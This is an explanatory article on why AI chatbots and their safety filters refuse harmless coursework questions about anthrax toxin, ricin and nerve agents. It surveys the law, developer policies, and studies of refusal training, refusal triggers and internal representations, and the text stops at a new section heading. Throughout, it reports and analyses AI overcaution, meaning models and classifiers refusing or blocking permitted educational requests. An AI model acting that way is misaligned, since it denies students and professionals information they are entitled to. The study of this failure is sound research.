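# Why AI models refuse textbook questions about pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons

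## What textbooks teach about dangerous agents, and what counts as a wrongful refusal

The developers of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini train the underlying AI models to decline requests that could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic also run automated filters around their models. Anthropic's filters, which it calls safety classifiers, are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they rate as dangerous. Developers pay particular attention to biological and chemical weapons because one successful attack could kill a great many people. Sometimes a student asks how anthrax makes people ill, or what the poison ricin does inside a cell, and gets a refusal, even though any introductory textbook has an answer. This is usually called over-refusal, which means that a model or its filter declines a harmless request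 it should have answered.

Whether a given refusal was wrongful depends on what the person asked for, so it helps to start with some actual questions.

### Three coursework questions

Introductory microbiology courses teach how anthrax toxin harms cells. *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, releases three proteins, none of which does much damage alone. Protective antigen attaches to the surface of a cell and joins with copies of itself to form a pore through which the other two proteins enter. Edema factor then makes the cell overproduce cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, and the excess upsets the cell's water balance and causes swelling. Lethal factor cuts proteins that relay signals inside the cell, which cripples the immune cells that would normally fight the infection. The name "protective antigen" comes from vaccine research. Antibodies against this protein keep the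 toxin out of cells, so a vaccine can protect people by prompting the immune system to make them.

Biochemistry or cell biology courses cover why ricin stops protein synthesis. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, consists of two linked protein chains. One chain sticks to sugars on the cell's surface and gets the molecule inside. The other is an enzyme that removes a single base from the RNA of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. The damaged ribosome can no longer work with the helper proteins it needs at each step, so assembly stops and the cell eventually dies. The example is useful in a lecture because it shows how much the ribosome depends on its RNA.

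Nerve agents such as sarin come up in pharmacology and physiology courses, usually in the lecture on acetylcholine. Nerves release this chemical to make a muscle contract or a gland secrete, and the enzyme acetylcholinesterase then breaks it down. Nerve agents block the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and keeps signalling the muscles and glands, and the victim can die because the breathing muscles fail. Several ordinary medicines inhibit the same enzyme more gently, including donepezil for Alzheimer's disease and pyridostigmine for the muscle disorder myasthenia gravis. Many insecticides also inhibit it. Nursing students therefore learn the effects of nerve agents when they learn to recognise a poisoned farm worker by narrowed pupils, drooling and weak muscles, and that atropine is part of the treatment.

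### What the law restricts

Anthrax, ricin and sarin all appear on official lists of dangerous agents, but these lists don't restrict discussion of them.

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program oversees laboratories that work with select agents, which are pathogens and toxins dangerous enough that the government regulates their possession and transfer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program jointly. Its *Select Agents and Toxins List* includes ricin, *Bacillus anthracis* (which causes anthrax), and the viruses that cause smallpox and Ebola. It also includes agents that few people would associate with weapons, such as the staphylococcal toxins behind many cases of food poisoning, the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin, and a bacterium that wilts potatoes and tomatoes. According to the program's *FAQ*, the criteria for human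 pathogens and toxins include the effect of exposure on health, how contagious the agent is, and whether good treatments and vaccines exist. Officials must review the list every two years. They place the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse in a stricter class, Tier 1, which includes anthrax but not ricin. An agent's name is a poor guide to its legal status, since the list includes the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak but not its close relative, the virus that causes COVID-19.

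The regulations cover the possession, use and transfer of select agents. A laboratory has to register, and a person who knowingly keeps a select agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years. The Federal Select Agent Program states that the regulations place "no specific restrictions" on research papers about these agents, though it urges laboratories not to publish where they keep their stocks or how much they hold. A lecture on ricin doesn't require possessing any, and if a scientist may publish new research on it, a lecturer may certainly explain what has been in textbooks for decades.

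Nerve agents fall under an international treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty, which sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* includes mustard gas and the best-known nerve agents, sarin, soman, tabun and VX. It also includes ricin, which is on the American list too, and a nitrogen mustard called HN2, which was among the first drugs that doctors used against cancer.

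Inspectors use the schedules to determine what to check, but the OPCW explains that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. The definition depends largely on purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), says a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes listed by the OPCW include research, medicine, agriculture and protection against chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines Brochure* (2025) asks teachers to be aware that chemicals can serve as weapons and to pass on information about the relevant laws.

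US criminal law forbids teaching anyone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction if the instructor intends the lesson to serve a violent crime, or knows that the pupil intends to use it for one. The offence depends on both what is taught and the instructor's state of mind. The same two considerations are useful for judging what an AI model should answer.

### Uplift and intent

Knowing what an agent does to the body is different from knowing how to obtain it, make it, enhance it or deliver it to a victim. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes nearly the same distinction. It prohibits detailed steps for "creating, obtaining, magnifying, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions. In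 one worked example, a user asks whether the US select agent rules cover Ebola virus, and the approved answer is a plain yes, with the virus's tier.

Harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart in advanced research. Anthropic points out in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about the filters on one of its strongest models, that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Requests for help with such work are dual-use, meaning that the same help could serve a beneficial or a harmful end. Explaining how lethal factor disables an immune cell is very different from giving that kind of help.

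Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an answer, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that measured uplift by comparing how well two groups of participants did, one with only the internet and the other with Claude as well. A model's score on a biology quiz does not measure uplift because it lacks this comparison.

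By this standard a textbook fact gives almost no uplift, because it is already available in a textbook. A model can do more than a library, such as sorting good information from bad and helping a person who gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar procedure, and Anthropic gives both as reasons for concern. These abilities matter for long practical tasks but add very little to a paragraph about ribosomes.

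Intent is what the person means to do with the answer. Good or bad intent can occur with or without uplift, as four requests containing the word "ricin" show. A biochemistry student who asks why ricin stops protein synthesis has an innocent motive, and the answer gives no uplift. Someone with a grudge might type the same sentence, but the answer would bring them no closer to hurting anyone than an encyclopedia would. A toxicologist at a registered laboratory might have a good motive for wanting detailed help with handling ricin, but the same answer could be dangerous in other hands. Finally, someone with a grudge might ask for help making ricin, which is the case that safeguards exist for.

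A model can judge people's motives only from the text of the conversation, and people can lie. This is a serious problem for advanced requests, but it hardly matters for textbook questions because the answers contain so little that someone could use to cause harm. A model can therefore answer a student's textbook question without first working out whether the student is honest.

### The forms a refusal takes

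The simplest form is an outright no, in which the model itself writes that it cannot help.

A partial answer is harder to classify. Google says in *Our approach*, its account of how Gemini should behave, that if a user asks how to do the Tide Pod challenge, a dangerous stunt with laundry detergent, Gemini should explain in general terms what it is and what the risks are, without giving instructions. That is sensible when a full answer could hurt someone, but the same kind of response to a coursework question can amount to a refusal. If a student asks how sarin blocks acetylcholinesterase and learns only that sarin is deadly and banned by treaty, the question has not been answered. Counting refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss such cases.

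Sometimes a filter blocks an answer the model would have given. OpenAI explains in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that an extra automated check may delay a response, which then either continues or does not appear. A notice about this check does not by itself mean that OpenAI thinks the user broke a rule. In the thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* on OpenAI's user forum, one person complained of often getting the message "This content can't be shown" while debugging code or summarising papers for biology research. One person's experience does not show how common such blocks are.

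Anthropic more often uses a fallback, which hands a blocked request to a less capable model. When the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, for instance, Opus 5 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, a label shows which model wrote the reply, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case the conversation pauses. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude get no fallback unless they set one up. So if the filter blocks the same question from two students, one can get a slightly weaker answer while the other, who uses a study app built on Claude, gets none.

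A fallback on a harmless question seems to count as over-refusal, because the filter has treated a harmless request as a dangerous one. Anthropic classes it as a false positive. A fallback usually does less damage than a block. For example, explaining anthrax toxin does not require the most capable model, and Opus 5 should do it well.

### Counting wrongful refusals

Two rates describe how well a safeguard separates harmless requests from dangerous ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or the filter blocks. The true-positive rate is the share of dangerous requests that the safeguard catches. The counts below are invented.

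| Type of request | Refused or blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Meant to be refused | 19 | 1 | 20 |

The false-positive rate here is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The true-positive rate is 19 out of 20, or 95%. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect true-positive rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%, the worst possible.

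In this example, 40 of the 59 refusals, about two-thirds, went to people who had asked something harmless, even though both rates look respectable. This happens because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If the test had contained 1,000 requests of each type, the same rates would have produced 990 refusals, only 40 of them wrongful. A safeguard can therefore do well on a balanced test even if most of the people it refuses in daily use are students and nurses with harmless questions.

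A percentage improvement also doesn't show how many wrongful refusals remain. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, gave the same figure for harmless questions in elementary biology and medicine. A cut of that size would reduce the 40 wrongful refusals in the table to 6, but if a filter had begun by blocking 900 of the 1,000 harmless questions, it would leave 135. Fable 5 probably started nearer the second case, since Anthropic says it launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

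These calculations depend on someone first deciding how to classify each question. Test designers do this in different ways. For example, BioTIER, a set of biology questions for testing models, uses three levels of risk. The coursework questions about anthrax, ricin and nerve agents are easy to classify, but people start to disagree when questions are more detailed or closer to laboratory practice.

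### What developers say they mean to restrict

The clearest promise to students concerns an older model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* that the filters target extended, start-to-finish work on weapons and "are not intended to block general scientific discussion, educational content, or commonly available information". It repeats the sentence for programmers in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. All three coursework answers are educational and commonly available, so if Sonnet 4.5's filter blocked one, it made a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic admits that such mistakes happen. It also advises programmers whose products don't need biology or chemistry to avoid those topics where possible, which suggests that the subject alone raises the chance of a block.

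With Fable 5, in 2026, the policy itself became broader. Anthropic had concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It released the model with a filter that covered nearly all of biology, rather than delay the release for weeks or months to build a more precise one. Anthropic knew that, in the meantime, the filter would cause fallbacks on questions like the student's about anthrax, and accepted this. The fallback still counts as over-refusal because the student's question was harmless.

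The August update narrowed the filter. Anthropic now says users should see far fewer fallbacks when "learning about biology in an educational context". Dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and the company deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin. The newer Opus 5.5 has similar filters. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, people can still use Opus 5.5 for everyday health and educational questions, but dual-use requests in the same three fields go to Opus 5.

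Toxicology is also a university subject, and how ricin stops protein synthesis is a question in both toxicology and elementary biology. Anthropic's word "dual-use" implies that a basic question about mechanism should be allowed, which is the most natural reading of the policy. But a student can't tell from the published wording where elementary biology ends.

OpenAI's rule depends more on detail than on subject. Under the *Model Spec*, calling a question historical or informational does not justify giving detailed instructions for a weapon, but a general, factual account needs no special justification. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* takes the same approach to violence in general. The company aims to allow factual, historical and educational discussion and to leave out operational instructions. By these rules, all three coursework questions should get full answers. But OpenAI's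 help page on its extra biology checks has no equivalent of the Sonnet 4.5 promise about educational content.

Google puts more weight on context. In its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google rules out guides for building weapons and says it considers educational and scientific uses when judging an answer. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which governs what users may do, prohibits instructions for making or getting hold of regulated substances but allows for exceptions on educational or scientific grounds. Neither document names a pathogen, toxin or nerve agent, so a student has to infer, though reasonably, that a question about acetylcholinesterase is welcome.

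Models don't always follow the guidelines their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test how closely models follow the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It collected answers from 16 models for each set of guidelines and used AI models to judge the answers. In the main comparison, a developer's model judged whether another model from the same developer had followed that developer's guidelines. Even then, the audit found significant and consistent gaps. The prompts covered the guidelines as a whole, so the audit did not measure an error rate for questions about anthrax or ricin in particular.

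## How refusal training teaches a model to react to words

A model that refuses to explain how ricin works could usually explain it, since its developers trained it on a great deal of text about biochemistry. It refuses because of a later stage, refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Much of the over-refusal of coursework questions is an unintended side effect of the examples developers choose and what a model can learn from them.

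### Training a model to decline

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers feed it an enormous amount of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage about ribosomes, but it doesn't reliably answer or decline questions.

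Refusal training usually starts with fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Each example pairs a request with the reply the developers want. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that developers usually pair harmful requests with refusals, and add harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

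For each example, the training software calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the desired reply. If the model gave a refusal a probability of 1% when it should have refused, the loss is about 4.6. At 99% it is only 0.01. The software then changes the parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the total:

total loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers)

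The weight α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. A larger α puts more emphasis on refusing.

Many developers add a training stage based on preferences. People, or another AI model, compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. When the request is harmful, the guidelines favour the reply that declines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score replies by predicting these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, skips the second model and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

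All these methods train the model to produce a particular reply. In their basic form, the training examples don't separately label what the person wanted or what made the request harmful. If the same apology follows every harmful request, the model can reduce its loss by producing that apology, whichever feature of the request triggers it.

### When a name predicts the label

This makes shortcut learning possible, where a system picks up an easy feature that happens to go with the right answer in its training data instead of the feature its developers had in mind. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an older case from language research. Researchers tested whether models could work out how the meaning of one sentence bears on another, for example whether the two sentences contradict each other. Models could do well by looking for negations or for words that the sentences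 shared, without working out what either sentence meant.

The name of a dangerous agent is a very good shortcut for deciding whether to refuse. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 training requests that name ricin (the numbers here are invented). The people who write these examples are looking for dangerous requests, so 990 are harmful and labeled "refuse", and the other 10 are harmless and labeled "answer". A model that refuses whenever the name appears is right 99% of the time.

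Once a model has learned this rule, its remaining errors give it little to learn from. Suppose it now gives refusal a probability of 99% for every request that names ricin. Its prediction is off by 0.01 on each of the 990 harmful requests and by 0.99 on each of the ten harmless ones. The errors add up to 19.8, compared with 500 when the model was guessing at 50%. These errors drive the adjustments in standard training, and they have shrunk by about 96% even though the model still can't tell a question about how ricin works from a request for help making it. Further training on the ten exceptions might teach it the difference, or it might just memorise them.

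After the developer releases the model, 2 of the next 1,000 real questions that name ricin are harmful. The model follows the rule and refuses all 1,000, including the 998 harmless ones, so the rule's accuracy falls from 99% to 0.2%.

The rule hasn't changed. Its false-positive rate was also 100% in training, where it refused all ten harmless requests, but ten mistakes in a thousand are easy to overlook. The problem came from the mix of training examples, which was nothing like the mix of questions people ask, even though every label was correct.

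Real models combine many features, and a developer who noticed the imbalance could add more harmless questions about ricin. Still, the example leads to a testable prediction. If models learn surface cues (features of the wording or subject that a system can detect without working out what the person wants), they should refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### The first tests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as asking how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. Others are closer to coursework and ask what a drug or a crime is, or why a war began. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

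Meta's Llama 2 did worst. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), it fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 10 of the 25 requests for a definition and 8 of the 25 questions about historical events. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those asked for private details about fictional characters. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also answered most of the unsafe ones.

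Röttger and colleagues attributed the wrongful refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that models rely too heavily on certain words and miss a meaning that any person would see. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe requests when Meta trained Llama 2 for safety. This is the same pattern as in the ricin example. They could not check their suspicion because Meta had not published the training data.

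Two of their results fit this account less well. When they removed the system prompt, full refusals by Llama 2 fell from 38% to 14%, although its training was the same, so system prompts can evidently strengthen or weaken the effect of a learned cue. When a prompt was explicitly about a video game, Llama 2 often mentioned the game in its refusal, which shows that it had registered the harmless context but still refused.

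*XSTest* soon became too easy for newer models. Llama 3 could answer nearly all of its safe prompts, according to Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), who automated the writing of harder ones for *OR-Bench*. They had one AI model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless requests on a similar theme, then kept those that a panel of three other models voted safe. They ended up with 80,000 prompts in ten categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm. They also picked out about 1,000 hard prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and kept 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

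Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates ranked the models identically. For example, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard safe prompts. A later version refused only 13%, but it also blocked just 62% of the toxic prompts.

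We would expect a correlation this strong if refusals depended largely on features that harmful and harmless prompts share, because a more cautious model would then refuse more of both. The correlation doesn't prove that developers must accept this trade-off. Llama 2's largest version refused 96% of the hard prompts, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 model refused only 3%. Claude 3 Opus refused 91%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44%. These figures exaggerate how often people are refused, since the researchers chose the hard prompts because models had refused them before.

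Neither *XSTest* nor *OR-Bench* has a category for pathogens, toxins or chemical weapons. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with matched research prompts that vary the biological target. *XSTest* and *OR-Bench* establish the general pattern, but they examined finished models, so they could not show that refusal training had caused it.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues tested the cause directly by measuring refusals before and after training. They took harmful training requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove only what made each one harmful. One request about breaking into an office filing cabinet became a question about how to open the cabinet and get documents out legally and securely. The researchers call these harmless remnants refusal triggers.

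Before training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these remnants. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When most of the weight in training went to helpful answers (an α of 0.2), it still refused 71%. The researchers then reworded the remnants in three steps, each further from the original. By the last step, the question no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. The refusal rate at that step was 45%.

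The drop from 71% to 45% suggests that refusals depend on similarity to the training requests. But 45% is still a high rate for questions that share so little wording with those requests, so the model can't have been reacting only to a list of forbidden words. It had also learned to refuse on broader resemblances, perhaps of topic or phrasing. A student's question about anthrax may therefore resemble harmful training requests in the word "anthrax", in its subject, and in the ordinary phrasing of a request for an explanation.

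The choice of harmless examples also mattered a great deal. When Xue and colleagues paired the refusals with about 22,000 general-purpose examples of helpful answers, the trained model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. When they instead used 248 harmless examples made from the remnants, it refused 1%. On the hard prompts from *OR-Bench*, the same change lowered the refusal rate from nearly 100% to 59%, still well above the 17% before training. However, the matched examples also made the model comply with more harmful requests, 2% to 8% depending on the test, compared with 0% to 1%.

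This training was much cruder than a commercial developer's, since no company would release a chatbot that refuses arithmetic. The comparison still supports the main point of the ricin example. Thousands of harmless examples about other things did little to correct the model's reaction to the cue, while a few hundred that contained the cue did much more. Other researchers, including the FalseReject project, have built training data on the same principle.

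Kim and Kim instead varied the replies in the training data and kept the requests the same. A typical refusal has two parts, a stock sentence ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of what is wrong. They fine-tuned four base models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, using refusals with both parts, with only one part, or with an explanation that named the particular request. They then tested the models on the safe prompts from *XSTest* and on two sets of harmful requests. The results for two of the models are below.

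| Reply to harmful requests in training | Llama 3.1 8B: safe prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: safe prompts answered | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stock sentence and explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0–1% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2–3% | 56% | 1–5% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2–6% | 75% | 4–6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% | 4–5% | 83% | 6–8% |

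The training in the first and last rows used the same harmful requests and taught the model not to comply with them, yet the share of safe prompts that Llama answered doubled between the two. A stock refusal suits any harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it from almost any cue that harmful requests share. To explain why counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to use the part of the request about counterfeiting. Kim and Kim similarly conclude that stock refusals make models more sensitive to superficial cues. As in the filing cabinet experiment, fewer wrongful refusals came with slightly more compliance with harmful requests, most clearly in the Mistral model.

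Llama also answered more of the safe prompts when the stock sentence came last (60%) than when it came first (39%). A likely reason is that a model writes its reply in order, so an apology at the start commits it to refusing before it has written anything about the request.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports on methods that estimate how much each word in a prompt contributed to a refusal. In 82% of cases, the best method for Llama 3.1 8B identified the same word that people had marked as sensitive. The paper's examples of words that trigger refusals include "toxic", so this problem may affect people studying toxicology.

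Some triggers make no sense to a human reader. According to *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), models in the Qwen and Gemma families often reacted to "ians", a fragment that ends words such as "Italians" and "physicians". They probably learned this because the fragment was common in harmful training requests about groups of people. Llama models had more varied triggers, so the cues a model learns seem to depend on who trained it and how.

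### Why correct labels aren't enough

A model can go on refusing harmless questions even when its training includes similar questions with the right answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines how training on one request affects the replies to others.

They define a margin for each harmless question, which is the logarithm of the probability of a refusal minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. A larger margin means that the model leans more towards refusing. Each training step on harmful requests moves the parameters in some direction. To a close approximation, the margin for the harmless question then changes by:

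learning rate × (overlap with refusing the question − overlap with answering it)

"Overlap" here measures how closely the training step on harmful requests points in the same direction as a step that would teach the model to refuse the harmless question, or as one that would teach it to answer. If the overlap with the refusal step is larger, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless question, even though no training example includes that refusal.

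Chen and colleagues found this imbalance when they measured a small version of Llama 2. Harmful requests also produced very similar training steps, so their effects added up, while the steps from harmless questions pointed in many directions and reinforced each other less. A few correctly answered questions about ricin therefore have to work against a large, consistent push toward refusal. The measurements come from one small model from 2023, and the calculation describes single small steps, not a whole training run. Still, it explains how a model trained only on correct labels can over-refuse.

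In related work, researchers picture a safety decision boundary, an imaginary border inside the model between prompts it answers and prompts it refuses. At each stage of processing, or layer, the model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. Prompts that the model treats alike tend to have similar lists, so researchers can plot prompts as points and see which lie close together. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, found that wrongly refused prompts tended to lie near the border, between the clearly harmless and the clearly harmful ones.

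Pan and colleagues used this to find harder test questions. They generated a large pool of harmless prompts that sound harmful, found some that several models refused, and selected others that lay in the same direction from the harmful ones. Their test, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts in seven languages. In English, the smallest Llama 2 model refused 6% of the general pool but 61% of the selected prompts. A medium-sized DeepSeek model refused 5% and 9%. Some increase was expected because refused prompts guided the selection, but the large difference between the two models suggests that the border's position depends heavily on a model's training.

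Results in other languages also suggest that refusal training teaches a model to react to words. The Llama 2 model that refused 61% of the selected prompts in English refused 16% in Japanese, 8% in French and 1% in Italian. The prompts weren't translations of one another, so the comparison is rough. But if Meta used mostly English examples in refusal training, the model would have learned mostly English cues, which would produce a gap like this.

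Researchers can find the border, but they can't yet move it easily. After Pan and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on prompts from near the border, its refusal rate on MORBench fell only from 32.6% to 31.8%.

### Whether a refusal means the model judged the question harmful

The video game prompts in *XSTest* cast some doubt on whether a model that refuses a question has found something wrong with it, as we would normally assume of a person. Since 2025, several groups have looked inside models to see whether harm and refusal share the same representation.

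The most direct evidence comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They examined the model's internal representation of each prompt at two places, the last word of the user's request and the end of the full prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few formatting markers. At each place, they recorded the representations of harmful requests the model correctly refused and harmless ones it correctly answered. Then they checked which of these two groups the model's mistakes resembled.

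At the last word of the request, the model's internal state for harmless questions it went on to refuse resembled its state for other harmless questions. By the end of the prompt, it resembled the state for refused requests. For harmful requests that the model wrongly answered, the state first resembled that for other harmful requests, then that for answered ones. So in these cases the model's internal state had distinguished harmless from harmful requests fairly well, but its reply went against that distinction.

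Zhao and colleagues also compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests with the direction that separates refusals from answers. In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

To test for cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. When they shifted a model's internal state in the harm direction, its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting it in the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". They concluded that this second shift makes a model refuse without changing its judgement of harm.

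This conclusion is only partly secure, because "No" is also a natural word for refusing, and the refusal shift might have produced it regardless of any judgement. A reader raised a similar point under the online summary of the work, and the reply was that the shift may indeed just prompt words associated with refusing. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence on whether the judgement of harm survives a push towards refusal.

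Later studies of other models found a similar separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that the signal separating harmful from harmless requests was weak and peaked in the middle layers. Refusals came with a large change in the late layers. That change was almost unrelated to the harm signal, with a similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Researchers could already tell harmful from harmless prompts by looking inside the base models, and the part of the computation that produces refusals was stronger in the trained versions. It seems that a model learns much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests from ordinary text, and that later training mainly teaches it how to respond.

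Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied a different kind of mistake. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary tasks, such as translation or sentiment rating, on sentences about something violent or illegal. In the model's internal representations, wrongly refused translations lay among the translations the model completed, not among refused harmful requests. The direction from answered to wrongly refused tasks had a similarity of about 0.4 to the direction of correct refusals, so the two kinds of refusal overlap only partly. The researchers could tell the two apart as early as the first layer, but they caution that this may only reflect differences in wording, because the prompts came from different collections.

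Pan and colleagues found that wrongly refused prompts lie near the border, which suggests that models do confuse them with harmful ones. This can be consistent with the point above if the confusion arises late. Pan and colleagues looked at the last layer, while Chen and colleagues, who looked at several, found that harmful and wrongly refused prompts formed separate groups at layer 13 of their model and overlapped more and more in deeper layers.

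These studies have limits. Finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it when it replies. The results describe groups of prompts, so some wrongly refused questions may well have looked harmful from the start. The work also requires access to a model's internals, so most of it covers small open models and may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. But the evidence is good enough to reject the everyday assumption that a model refuses a question because it has classed it as harmful. A refusal to answer a question about anthrax toxin is weak evidence that the model classed the question as harmful, and even weaker evidence that the question was actually harmful.

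### The argument that intent is hidden

Another explanation is that these refusals are sensible caution. A model usually can't tell from one message what a person intends, so the subject may be the best evidence it has. On this view, a model that reacts to the name ricin is making the best use of very little information.

Harmless and harmful requests often do look alike. Cui and colleagues discuss a prompt from a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and a thief could easily send the same message. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, then put the requests to them in new conversations. The predictions were least accurate overall for weapons, where they were right 86% to 92% of the time. Gondil attributes this to the overlap between harmful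 questions about weapons and legitimate ones, such as those in history or chemistry.

Even so, uncertainty about intent doesn't automatically justify a refusal. In the ricin example, 2 of the 1,000 real questions were harmful, so there were 499 harmless questions for each harmful one. Refusing all of them is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful question prevents more damage than 499 wrongful refusals cause. That could easily be true when the answer would seriously help someone with a weapon, because the damage might be enormous. A textbook paragraph gives almost no such help, so even a small harm to each student outweighs the benefit of withholding it. Both answers would be about ricin, so the subject alone can't determine whether a refusal is justified.

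Röttger and colleagues think it is reasonable to tolerate some over-refusal if it makes a model significantly safer, and they suggest that a model might refuse certain requests even when they are set in fiction. Refusing a fictional request makes sense when the answer would include dangerous detail, which is just as usable outside the story, but this is no reason to refuse a definition.

The argument is also a poor explanation of models' behavior. If models refused in response to hidden intent, their refusals should not depend on where a stock apology appeared in the training data. Kim and Kim gave every version of a model the same test questions, with the same clues about what the person wanted, yet the share of safe prompts that Llama answered ranged from 39% to 80% across versions. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6%. Concern about intent would not lead a model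 to react to "ians" or refuse arithmetic either. Models can also answer requests despite uncertainty, since Gondil reports a refusal rate of 0.3% for borderline requests, compared with 57% for those rated likely harmful.

Gondil also found that models refused almost no request between 40% and 60% of the time, but this isn't evidence on this question. Gondil takes it to mean that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and answering. But the study used only three wordings of each request, and three attempts can't produce a rate in that range.

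A model can't verify a user's intent, which can justify some refusals. The clearest cases are requests for detailed, practical help, such as a toxicologist's question about handling ricin, because a mistake could do great harm and a legitimate researcher may be able to get help elsewhere. A developer could reasonably accept many wrongful refusals of such requests.

It can't justify refusing to stop a Python process, because the wording makes the harmless meaning clear. It is also a poor reason for refusing to rate the sentiment of an unpleasant sentence, as Maskey and colleagues' model sometimes did, because the user already has the sentence and a rating adds nothing dangerous. It doesn't justify refusing to explain why ricin stops protein synthesis either, because that answer is safe to give to anyone.

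## How filters around the model block harmless questions

Unlike refusal training, which changes the model itself, a safety classifier works outside the model. It can stop a question before the model receives it or cut off an answer partway through. Classifiers are also trained on examples, so they can pick up the same shortcuts. But a classifier also has a threshold, which its developer can lower to block more or raise to block less. The broad filter on Fable 5 came from a deliberate choice to block more.

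### What happens to a question

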